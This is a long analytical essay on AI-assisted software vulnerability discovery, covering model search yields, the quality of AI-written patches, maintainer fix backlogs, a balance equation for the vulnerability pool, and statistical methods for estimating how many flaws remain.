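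Better direction helps with the first kind of miss. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a bare instruction to look for vulnerabilities with a detailed prompt plus a map of which functions call which. The prompt and map raised the severity-weighted yield by 86% for a small model and by 36% and 20% for two stronger ones. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, the gain was 2%, within the noise. The strongest models seem to find their own way around the code, so a better map probably won't help them find more once their yield levels off.

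De Wachter and colleagues rely almost entirely on choosing where to search. Their harness uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious functions, such as those resembling code that programmers had already repaired. A model small enough to run on a gaming PC then ranks the functions, and stronger AI agents and people check the top of the list. On its own, the small model is nearly useless for telling a faulty function from its repaired version, scoring 0.56 where 0.5 is chance. The campaign nevertheless confirmed 187 memory errors across more than 4,000 projects, 160 of them of high or critical severity in the worst case. It favoured projects with no known record of fuzzing. Software that nobody has searched much evidently still contains easy-to-find flaws, whatever is happening to Firefox.

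Price is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. In the Windows tests, GPT-6 Sol's first 51 bugs cost about $1,500, or roughly $30 each. DeepSeek's model found only 19 bugs in all, but at $11 each. The researchers estimated that those 19 would have earned more in bug bounties than Grok's 25, which cost about twenty times as much to find. A defender with a fixed budget might do better with several cheap models than with one expensive one.

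The most abrupt rise in findings after a change of AI system came in radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. The project had already been through years of static analysis and fuzzing. Its maintainer, who writes as pancake, had early access to OpenAI's security programme and fixed everything it found early in 2026. In October pancake signed up for a new Anthropic service that scans open-source projects with Mythos. Two weeks later 372 reports arrived in one email, and *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) says pancake spotted no false positives among them. That is about one report for every 2,700 lines of a program that had appeared clean under the previous system. Radare2 is a hobby project with one maintainer, so the result may apply more to neglected code than to browsers.

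### Which kinds of flaw

Of Mozilla's 271 bugs, 180 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports on a September 2026 Google analysis of software more widely. It found that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely than others to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine from a distance. The 45 AI findings in curl were trivial, but AI tools have found serious bugs elsewhere.

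The mix of bug classes is harder to interpret because it depends largely on what each system looks for and how it confirms a find. Mozilla published a somewhat arbitrary sample of twelve of its bug reports, and at least nine describe memory errors. Its pipeline grew out of a fuzzing system, and the easiest way to check whether a test has succeeded is with a tool that detects invalid memory access. De Wachter and colleagues looked only for memory errors. OpenAI's kernel search counted flaws that lead to full control of the machine.

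A missing permission check sets off no such alarm. In December 2026, Anthropic tested language models on these logic bugs, both to detect known ones and to find unknown ones. If systems get better at finding them, counts of logic flaws will rise steeply in both old and new code. Most of that rise would reflect a change in what searchers can confirm, though it will look like a shift between classes of vulnerability.

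For the same reason, if AI searches found fewer and fewer bugs in a C program, that would be evidence about its memory errors and little else. Race conditions and logic errors like those in Ubuntu's Rust commands could remain.

### Could an expert have found them all?

Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which is probably true of the bugs it saw. Its published examples are intricate, but an engineer can follow each one.

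Understanding a flaw once someone has demonstrated it is much easier than finding it, though. With AI, Carlini found several remotely exploitable kernel overflows, a kind of flaw of which he said, "I have never found one of these in my life before". Experts had 20 years to notice the XSLT flaw and 27 to notice the one in OpenBSD. In terms of the discovery curve, each hour of expert attention always had some chance of finding these flaws, but the chance was tiny and there were few experts. Models have made those hours much easier to supply. Mozilla's remark is therefore good evidence about the kind of flaw in the pool but provides very little evidence about how many there are.

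Mozilla's system also reports a bug only if the model can build a test that demonstrates it, and engineers must then understand the bug well enough to repair it. Mozilla's engineers would therefore never see a flaw too strange for the model to demonstrate. The remark also dates from April 2026 and concerns one early model. Since then, GPT-6 Cyber has found 81 more high-severity flaws in the same browser, which either Mozilla's searches had missed or its programmers had added afterwards.

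If the remark is right, a well-funded intelligence agency with elite researchers may already have found the same bugs, and some of the April fixes may have destroyed attacks that somebody was holding in reserve. Mozilla argues, more hopefully, that attackers benefit from the gap between what machines can find and what a patient expert can, because only attackers can spend months on a single bug. That advantage shrinks once defenders' machines can match the expert. But the kernel figures show that defenders have to keep up with new models. A defender who had searched with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and repaired all 166 flaws would still have been exposed to anyone with October's model.

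## What refills the pool: new code, faulty fixes and findings left unfixed

AI searches removed vulnerabilities from Firefox and the Linux kernel faster than any earlier method, but programmers kept adding new ones to both. How far the pool of vulnerabilities can shrink depends on how quickly programmers add new ones and whether anyone fixes those already found.

### The balance equation

Let *N* be the number of vulnerabilities in the pool and *b* the inflow, the number that programmers add each year. Let *r* be the rate at which people find and fix them, so that a vulnerability lasts 1/*r* years on average. The pool then changes at the rate

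d*N*/d*t* = *b* − *rN*

If *b* is zero, no new vulnerabilities arrive and searchers gradually drain the pool. Otherwise the pool settles at *N* = *b*/*r*, where removals equal arrivals.

Suppose programmers add 100 vulnerabilities a year and *r* is 0.25. The pool settles at 400, and people find and fix 100 a year. Then a better tool raises *r* to 1. The pool still holds 400 on that day, so finds jump to a rate of 400 a year, but both numbers start falling at once:

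| Year with the new tool | Found and fixed in the year | Left at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 290 | 210 |
| 2 | 170 | 141 |
| 3 | 126 | 115 |
| 5 | 103 | 102 |

In the long run, people again find 100 vulnerabilities a year, whatever their skill, because the steady rate of finds is *r* × *b*/*r*, which equals *b*. When finds fall back to their old level after a surge, the pool in this example still holds a quarter of what it did before.

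In the equation, all vulnerabilities are equally easy to find. If they differ, each kind has its own inflow and its own rate of discovery, and the hardest kinds to find accumulate. Suppose 5 of the 100 vulnerabilities that arrive each year are of a kind that no current method detects. After twenty years, the code contains 100 of them, and none appear in the record of finds.

### When repairs lag behind finds

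The equation also assumes that whoever finds a vulnerability fixes it. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) drops that assumption and splits the pool into unknown vulnerabilities and a backlog of known ones awaiting repair. New code adds unknown vulnerabilities, and discovery moves them into the backlog. Some disappear without a report, for instance when a programmer deletes an old feature. The team can clear only a limited amount of the backlog in a given time.

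Faster searching therefore produces a temporary surge of findings as the old pool drains, then a steady stream that depends on the inflow of new vulnerabilities. The backlog stays under control only if, on average, the team can fix more findings than arrive.

In the example above, suppose the team can fix 150 vulnerabilities a year. Before the new tool, it keeps up with the 100 found each year. Afterwards, the team finds vulnerabilities faster than it can fix them for almost two years, and the backlog peaks at about 160. The team needs about six years to clear it. Throughout that time, the whole pool, known and unknown, shrinks by only 50 a year, because 100 new vulnerabilities arrive for every 150 fixed. If the team can fix only 90 a year, the backlog never clears, and a better search tool doesn't help.

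Faghani also simulated a company network of 260 connected systems, using invented values. With discovery running at eight times its normal speed, doubling repair capacity reduced the backlog and the damage from break-ins more than dividing the network into sealed-off parts did. The paper's abstract puts more weight on dividing the network, but its results for this case don't support that emphasis.

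### New code

The inflow of vulnerabilities is the amount of new code times the number of vulnerabilities per line times the share that gets past review before release. AI tools affect all three factors.

The evidence on AI-written code is thin. *AI Gets Scary Good at Spotting Code Bugs*, a March 2026 news article in The Daily Perspective, reports that AI-written code has 1.7 times as many bugs as human code, including critical ones. That figure covers bugs of every kind, so the ratio for vulnerabilities could be higher or lower. In April, Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that programs people generate on demand are usually full of vulnerabilities, because the models write insecure code and many of the people directing them don't understand security. Newer models may do better, but Schneier leaves open how much better.

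If AI also lets programmers write more code, the effects multiply. Suppose a team writes three times as much, with 1.7 times as many vulnerabilities per line. Its inflow rises from 100 a year to 510. Even with *r* at 1, the pool settles at 510, more than the 400 it held before the better search tool arrived.

Reviewers would have to catch about 80% of the new vulnerabilities before release to bring the inflow back to 100. Schneier's optimistic scenario now goes beyond removing the easily findable vulnerabilities to leaving almost none in new code, if AI tools become good enough at finding and patching them. A model that can find a 20-year-old flaw in Firefox should also be able to find a similar one in last week's changes.

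But 80% is a demanding target for one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde's best single configuration found only 60% of the confirmed flaws, so a team would probably need several different models. Running several may be affordable, because a reviewer has to examine only the changed code and the code it interacts with.

Scanning released code with the same tool that reviewed it would find almost none of the vulnerabilities that review missed. Suppose that, of the 510, review catches the 410 easy ones and misses 100 hard ones, which people later find at a rate of only 0.1 a year each. The pool of hard vulnerabilities then grows towards 1,000. Review still helps a great deal, since the easy vulnerabilities are the ones most attackers would find.

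Programmers can also introduce fewer vulnerabilities by making some kinds of mistake impossible to write. The best-documented example is Android, where memory errors fell after the team switched to a different language for new code.

### Faulty fixes

A repair can leave part of a vulnerability in place or introduce a new one. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined 4,080 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 7% of those fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

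*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) finds that fixes are commonly incomplete because developers treat the symptom of a crash instead of its cause, overlook similar modules with the same flaw, or make a new mistake during the repair. A search for overlooked modules found two more incomplete fixes. Other vulnerabilities need several patches, and Qi, Li and Wang (2026) note in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* that people find it hard to analyse and apply them all. Anyone who applies only the first patch may remain exposed.

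If 7% of repairs do nothing, the steady level of the pool rises by only about 8%, from *b*/*r* to *b*/(0.93*r*). It would be more worrying if AI wrote most fixes and got far more of them wrong.

CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* contrasts the hope that AI could fix vulnerabilities almost as fast as they appear with a test by the password-manager company 1Password. The test, described in Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, used six serious vulnerabilities that maintainers had recently disclosed and repaired, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to patch every vulnerability 540 times, with varying tools and instructions. Both models then graded every patch, and people looked at cases where the two disagreed. The researchers discarded 400 attempts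 in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it in place, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the instructions contained only correct information and fell to 15% when they were wrong about the cause or the repair. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that more than a third of the working patches were fragile. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, an attacker's text could reach a component that executes expressions. The proper repair was to replace that component with a restricted one. The models often kept the dangerous component and blocked certain characters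 in the text instead, so a differently worded attack might still reach it.

If a project merged such patches without checking them, at most 46% would shrink the pool of vulnerabilities, so the pool would settle at more than twice its former level. The project would also have recorded the remaining vulnerabilities as fixed, so nobody would be looking for them.

The researchers deliberately made this test hard by choosing vulnerabilities whose real fixes touched several files, functions or paths through the code. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the tools fix simpler bugs, such as a missing bounds check that needs one line. The researchers also kept the tools' default settings and limited spending, and 1Password later acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have reduced the models' performance. Anthropic responded that writing patches had outpaced checking them,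 and recommended that teams run the patched program instead of only inspecting the code, with experts making the final decision.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal effort in which AI agents wrote all the fixes and tested them against running services, while people reviewed important changes. OpenAI had to roll back 0.53% of the fixes, about a hundredth of 1Password's failure rate.

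The two numbers measure different failures, though. A team rolls back a fix when it breaks something, but may keep one that leaves the vulnerability open without causing disruption. A patch that failed 1Password's test could therefore count as a success in OpenAI's figure. OpenAI also had advantages that most maintainers lack, including realistic test environments and engineers who knew the code. Its figure is good evidence that AI-written fixes need not disrupt a well-run service, but weaker evidence that they remove the vulnerabilities.

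How much faulty patches refill the pool depends on the share that get through review. Suppose reviewers accept every patch that fixes the vulnerability without adding another, and reject nine out of ten of the rest. Out of 1,000 patches like 1Password's, they would merge 461 good ones and 54 faulty ones. About one merged fix in ten would be faulty, not far above Li and Paxson's 7%. So AI could write most fixes without refilling the pool much, but only if people or other tools check them thoroughly.

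### Reports that nobody acts on

Even good reports often go unanswered. Lbath and colleagues compiled the share of reports that developers had fixed in several programmes:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, Google's team of researchers (2019–2021) | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
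| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after a check by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI agent submitting to bug bounties | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent without that check | 3,216 | 5% |

Big Sleep, Project Zero and FuzzingBrain sent small numbers of selected reports to outside maintainers, who fixed 58 to 94% of them. The last five programmes sent reports in bulk, and developers fixed only 5 to 26% of them. OSS-Fuzz tests projects that have joined the service, so its reports are part of their routine.

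Selection probably explains part of the gap. KIberblick's article *Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had fixed 80% of the 120 findings from the German site's own small AI search of open-source software. The site checks each finding before contacting a maintainer and includes a demonstration. But, as Lbath and colleagues caution, the programmes also differ in the software they search and in how serious their findings are.

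Some bugs counted as unfixed are fixed later. Syzbot's 26% counts only fixes within 90 days, but by Bursey and colleagues' separate count, developers eventually patched about 80% of its bugs. A low share today may therefore rise as later fixes arrive. Until then, the vulnerabilities stay in the pool, and attackers have more time to find them too. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the PHP language within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended.

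Large vendors seem to be coping better than volunteers. Lbath and colleagues found that three vendors shipped fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. Chrome's median time to fix bugs reported by outsiders was 36 to 45 days in 2026, compared with 44 in 2025. The median was 16 to 26 days for reports that listed an AI system as the finder. The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities and passes them on to vendors, and the yearly median fix time across those vendors has stayed between 96 and 119 days since 2016.

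### One ledger, several counts

The largest bulk programme belongs to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gives selected partners access to the Mythos model to search important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the totals. Anthropic (2026) gave these for 2 November:

| What the number counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
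| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings that maintainers have received | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers have patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) instead counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. KIberblick found that the 217 entries marked "fixed" are part of the 629.

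The ledger probably lags because Anthropic names the affected project only after the period of secrecy around a finding ends. The ledger also shows slower progress, with only 15 more findings fixed between early September and early November. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629.

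The choice of denominator matters even more, because maintainers can't fix a finding that nobody has sent them. The fair measure of their response is 629 fixes out of 5,087 reports, or 12%. It was 97 out of 1,596, or 6%, in May, when Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The 12% should rise, since about half of the 5,087 reports were less than two months old in November, and by convention a maintainer has 90 days before the finder publishes the details.

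Neither 5,087 nor 37,966 accurately measures what remains in the pool. About 28,000 candidates have had no outside review and have not reached a maintainer. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they gave priority to the most serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Their count of confirmed findings also includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total reported to maintainers fell between October and November, mainly because many findings duplicated others in the same programme.

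Maintainers also consider the findings less serious than the AI does. Of 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanning service, the project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Leaving some reports unfixed therefore does little harm.

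People are the limiting factor at every stage. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October but could review only about 6,000 by hand. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the main cost has moved from finding vulnerabilities to checking, patching and releasing. They divide the total cost of all stages by the number of genuine vulnerabilities.

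Suppose a model produces a candidate vulnerability for $10, an expert spends $200 checking it, and half the candidates are real. Preparing and reviewing each fix costs another $400. Each repaired vulnerability then costs $820, and would still cost $800 if the model were free. If a model costing $1 per candidate were right only a quarter of the time, the cost would rise to about $1,200. Cheaper searching therefore does little to shrink the pool unless checking and fixing also become cheaper.

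### Fixes that never arrive

Released fixes reach users slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of companies in which a patch for desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting in 2025.

Vulnerabilities in some devices are never fixed. Schneier points out that many internet-connected appliances and industrial machines have no security team behind them, and some can't be updated at all. AI increases the risk to these devices by helping attackers reverse-engineer published patches more quickly. In one demonstration that Lbath and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview turned public browser patches into working exploits within hours.

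### Can a team fix its way out?

Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues that a surge of findings should change how a team works as well as how fast. In the old codebase, faulty database queries and one other class accounted for more than 90% of the vulnerabilities. Once the safe function was in place, an automatic check rejected any new code that reached the database another way. Together, the function and the check eliminated the existing faulty queries and prevented new ones.

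In the earlier example, the pool holds 400 vulnerabilities and 100 more enter each year. If 60 of those 100 belong to a class that the team could make impossible, the balance equation shows that doing so would lower the pool to 160 and yearly repairs to 40. A fourfold improvement in searching would lower the pool further, to 100, but the team would still have to repair 100 vulnerabilities a year. Doing both would lower the pool and yearly repairs to 40 each. Better searching therefore reduces the team's exposure, but only a smaller inflow permanently reduces its repair work.

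Gaynor argues that even an overwhelmed team can make large changes if it accepts slower repairs of individual flaws for a while and divides each change into steps that are useful on their own. By Gaynor's count, such changes could address six of the ten leading causes of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2025, including the top three. Gaynor concedes that not every flaw has such a neat solution, but thinks better tools could make almost any flaw much less likely to recur.

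The best reply is that the surge is temporary and AI can also reduce the number of new vulnerabilities. A team that gets through the first wave and reviews all new code with the same models would then face far fewer of them, without redesigning anything. Schneier's optimistic scenario, which predates Gaynor's essay, supports this view, and so does Mozilla's surge of fixes in April 2026. Redesigns also carry risks, as Ubuntu's Rust commands showed.

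The reply works for a vendor that has paid engineers and automatic updates and can fix vulnerabilities faster than they arrive, but not for a volunteer who can fix 90 a year while 100 arrive. Even the vendor ships vulnerabilities that today's reviewers miss, and a better model could find them later. That risk doesn't apply to classes of vulnerability that the code can no longer contain, such as the class that frozen prototypes ruled out in Firefox.

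## Estimating how many vulnerabilities remain

A team choosing between repairing flaws one by one and redesigning its code would like to know how many are left, but it can't count flaws that nobody has found. Software researchers estimate the number with several methods borrowed from biologists, who use them to estimate animal populations without counting every animal. For vulnerabilities, these methods usually give a number that is too low, and researchers can rarely tell from the data alone by how much.

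### Two searches and their overlap

Suppose a biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs and finds marks on six. Since about a tenth of the second catch has marks, the 41 marked frogs are probably about a tenth of the pond, which makes the total about 424. This method is capture-recapture. If one search finds *n*₁ things, an independent search finds *n*₂, and *m* are in both, the estimated total is

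*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The frog example comes from Geer's *The Undiscovered* (2015), which recommends adding 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracting 1 from the result, which gives 377. To answer Schneier's question about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, Geer suggested hiring three or more independent teams to test the same software and comparing their lists.

Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* applies the method to a hypothetical product. In one year the company's engineers find 40 bugs and outside researchers find 20, including 4 that the engineers also found. The outsiders found a tenth of the engineers' bugs, so their 20 should be about a tenth of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 200. (The post gives the answer as 100, but its formula yields 200.) Together the two groups know of 56 bugs, so about 144 remain undiscovered.

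An overlap of four is small enough for luck to matter. Two shared bugs would have given an estimate of 400, and six would have given 133. Matching bugs is also harder than recognising a marked frog, because two reports can describe the same mistake in different words.

### Why the overlap is usually too large

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches, and it assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each of 100 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of 900 hard ones. Two independent searches will each find about 135 vulnerabilities, 90 easy and 45 hard. They will have about 83 in common, 81 easy and 2 hard. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 220, less than a quarter of the real number.

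The error always goes this way when the same vulnerabilities are hard for both searches. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that either search finds vulnerability *i*, the formula on average yields roughly

(Σ *p*ᵢ)² / Σ *p*ᵢ²

This equals the true number only if every *p*ᵢ is the same. Otherwise it is smaller.

Geer describes a remedy that Vander Wiel and Votta proposed in 1993 after simulating design reviews of the kind held at Bell Labs. They recommended sorting faults into groups of similar difficulty and estimating the size of each group separately. In the example this works on average, since two searches that each find 45 hard vulnerabilities, with an average of 2.25 in common, give an estimate of 900. But any real overlap is a whole number, and the estimate is about 2,000 with one shared find and about 500 with four. Defenders most need estimates for the hard vulnerabilities, which provide the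 least data.

Running the same AI model twice makes the problem worse, because a flaw that the model can't recognise will probably escape it both times. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's repeated searches of a gateway program, an average run of the most consistent model found 91% of what its two runs found together. Applying capture-recapture to these results would give an estimate that the two runs had found about 99% of the program's flaws. Yet no configuration in the experiment found more than 60% of the confirmed flaws in two runs.

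Different companies can repeat this mistake without knowing it. Sprague (2026) warns in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who rely on the same few models inherit the same blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which sells access to human researchers and so benefits from this view, but Galea Curmi and Wilde's results support it. If three firms test a program with the same model and get nearly identical lists, their agreement mostly reflects what that model tends to find.

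Searches can also overlap too little. If one team examines only a program's network code and another only its image decoder, they will find no bugs in common, and the formula will give an infinite total. Geer's independent teams would therefore need to search the same code using different methods.

Even perfectly chosen teams can't account for kinds of flaw that none of them can recognise. Microsoft's example is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Nobody could have counted such flaws before someone thought of the attack. Microsoft therefore limits the method to a specific, known class of bug and to the discovery methods available at the time.

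### Two catches in a row

The removal method needs no marks. The biologist hunts for a fixed time, takes the catch away, then hunts again for the same time. If both hunts catch the same fraction of the frogs present, the second catch is smaller only because of the frogs already removed. With catches of *n*₁ and *n*₂, the population at the start was

*N*₀ = *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂)

In Geer's example, the first hunt catches 78 frogs and the second catches 57. The second catch is 27% smaller, so the first hunt must have taken about 27% of the frogs in the pond, which originally held about 290.

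*The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a HackerOne blog post by Aggarwal and Singh, applies Geer's method to two teams that test the same software in turn. The first team finds 80 vulnerabilities, and the second finds 60 more after those are removed. The formula gives 320 vulnerabilities at the start, so 180 remain. Aggarwal and Singh then imagine an AI system that finds 800 vulnerabilities and then 720 more, which implies 8,000 at the start, and conclude that vulnerabilities are dense. That may be right, but the calculation is no evidence for it because they made up both pairs of numbers.

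The formula is very sensitive to chance because it depends on the difference between two counts. If a pool starts with 320 vulnerabilities and each search removes a quarter of those remaining, chance will typically move the gap between the two catches by about 12 in either direction. With a first catch of 80, a gap of 32 gives an estimate of 200, and a gap of 8 gives 800. If the second team finds as many as the first, the formula gives no estimate.

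Real AI searches show a more serious problem. The removal formula can closely predict how many bugs one model will find and still greatly underestimate how many the code contains. In the Windows tests by Kim and colleagues, Grok 4.7 found 18 new bugs in its first million tokens of work on each component and 6 in its second. The formula gives a total of 27 from those counts, and Grok ended with 25 after finding one more in the third stage. But GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs in the same components. Sol's first two stages, 51 and 22, imply a total of about 90, which it passed in its third stage.

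New code breaks the method in another way. In the previous section's example, programmers add 100 vulnerabilities a year to a pool of 400, and people find and fix 100 a year. Two successive catches of 100 make the formula divide by zero, as if the supply were endless. Geer suggested that a constant "hum" of patches might mean that flaws are too dense for repairs to reduce them. *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (Schneier, 2015) discussed Geer's column, and a reader objected that this ignores new vulnerabilities. The reader had seen constant rates of security patches in projects where almost all the patches fixed newly released code. The objection is sound, because a small, constantly refilled pool also produces a steady rate of finds.

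Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of bugs if some are fixed between the two searches. If Microsoft's hypothetical engineers had fixed half of their 40 bugs before the outsiders began, the outsiders would have found about 18 bugs, only 2 of which the engineers had also found, and the estimate would have risen from 200 to 360.

One solution is to count only flaws already present in a chosen version, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. Geer thought the removal method should be applied to their study. People reported 58 flaws from the 1998 version in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. The removal formula gives a total of about 112, which leaves about 25 undiscovered when the study ended in 2005. Ozment and Schechter's own model gives about 42 undiscovered. Both estimates assume that people searched equally hard in both halves, and both cover only flaws that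 searchers of that period could have found.

### What a fuzzer's rarest results reveal

A fuzzer runs a program on millions of inputs and can record how many of them take each path through the code. Dividing the number of paths that only one input has taken by the total number of inputs gives the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will take a new path. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German Enigma codes.

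The estimate works because any input, if removed from the record and added back, would reveal a new path only if no other input had taken the same one. The share of inputs with a path that no other input took therefore estimates how often a fresh input will reveal a new path. Its expected value also matches the formula for the next unit's yield on a discovery curve, but the estimate doesn't require knowing the probability of each path.

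*STADS* demonstrates this with a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimate of about one new path every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, so the next new path would take about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes. The fuzzer's usual display shows the time since the last new path, which fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds between the two readings, so anyone relying on it would have thought the search was speeding up.

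The estimate also puts an upper limit on the risk of an undiscovered crash. If no input has crashed the program, any input that does must be doing something new, so a crash can't be more likely than new behavior. This fuzzer ran about 125 million inputs a day, so a limit of one in 1.3 million would still allow nearly a hundred of the next day's inputs to crash the program.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the total number of paths. It uses *f*₁, the number seen exactly once, and *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice:

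total ≈ number found + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,400. At 24 hours the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the final estimate was 5,408, which left almost none to find. The first estimate was therefore too high and the second too low, though both errors were modest.

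The same reasoning applies to AI searches. Echo's three models found 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each found by only one model and 20 by two. Chao's formula, with a correction for having only three searches, gives a total of about 290, so the three models together would have found fewer than half. The estimate is rough. Any false alarms that Echo failed to remove probably came from only one model each, which would raise the estimate, while issues that are hard for all three models to find would lower it.

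### Where the fuzzing estimates go wrong

The mathematics assumes that the chance of reaching each path stays fixed. Modern fuzzers build on earlier inputs, so their chances improve as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. In the libjpeg-turbo experiment, for example, *STADS* forecast at 10 minutes that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point.

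Good–Turing also goes wrong when researchers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input tends to reach many pieces together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program with a rarely visited branch about 1,000 steps long. After 99 inputs, only 4 pieces of code have been reached exactly once. The hundredth input enters the long branch, and the number rises to 1,021. Good–Turing divides that number by the 100 inputs and gives a probability of 10.2, although no probability can exceed 1.

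Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece. There are three, so the chance is 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of their estimate was a fifth of Good–Turing's. They also found that a tester who waited for Good–Turing's estimate to fall below a chosen risk would waste about seven times as much time as one who used theirs.

*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing formulas systematically underestimate how much code a fuzzer can reach, possibly because of adaptive bias. The formulas are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for a large real program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets out a plan to generate artificial programs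 whose reachable code is known in advance and test twelve formulas on them. It also proposes a check for real programs. Researchers usually group a fuzzer's results into periods of, say, 15 minutes. Switching to 60 minutes shouldn't change the estimate much, so a formula is unreliable if its answer changes a lot.

These formulas describe only what one fuzzer can reach with one set of harnesses and sanitizers. *STADS* compares this to an ecologist's net, which never catches animals smaller than its mesh. A figure such as 99.7% therefore doesn't cover missing permission checks.

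### How often people find the same flaw

Rediscovery occurs when different searchers find the same vulnerability in practice. As Schneier argued about the NSA, the more often this happens, the more fixing a vulnerability hurts attackers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private collection of zero-days and their exploits. It estimated that others find and disclose 5.7% of such vulnerabilities within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before their vulnerabilities became public.

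In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rediscovery rates in vendors' own records. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if a second, independent party reported it before its details became public. They included only high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, plus medium-severity ones for OpenSSL.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rate |
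|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures replace an earlier version with inflated rates for Chrome. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, but Google's fuzzing system had generated many of those duplicates automatically. They then checked the records by hand.

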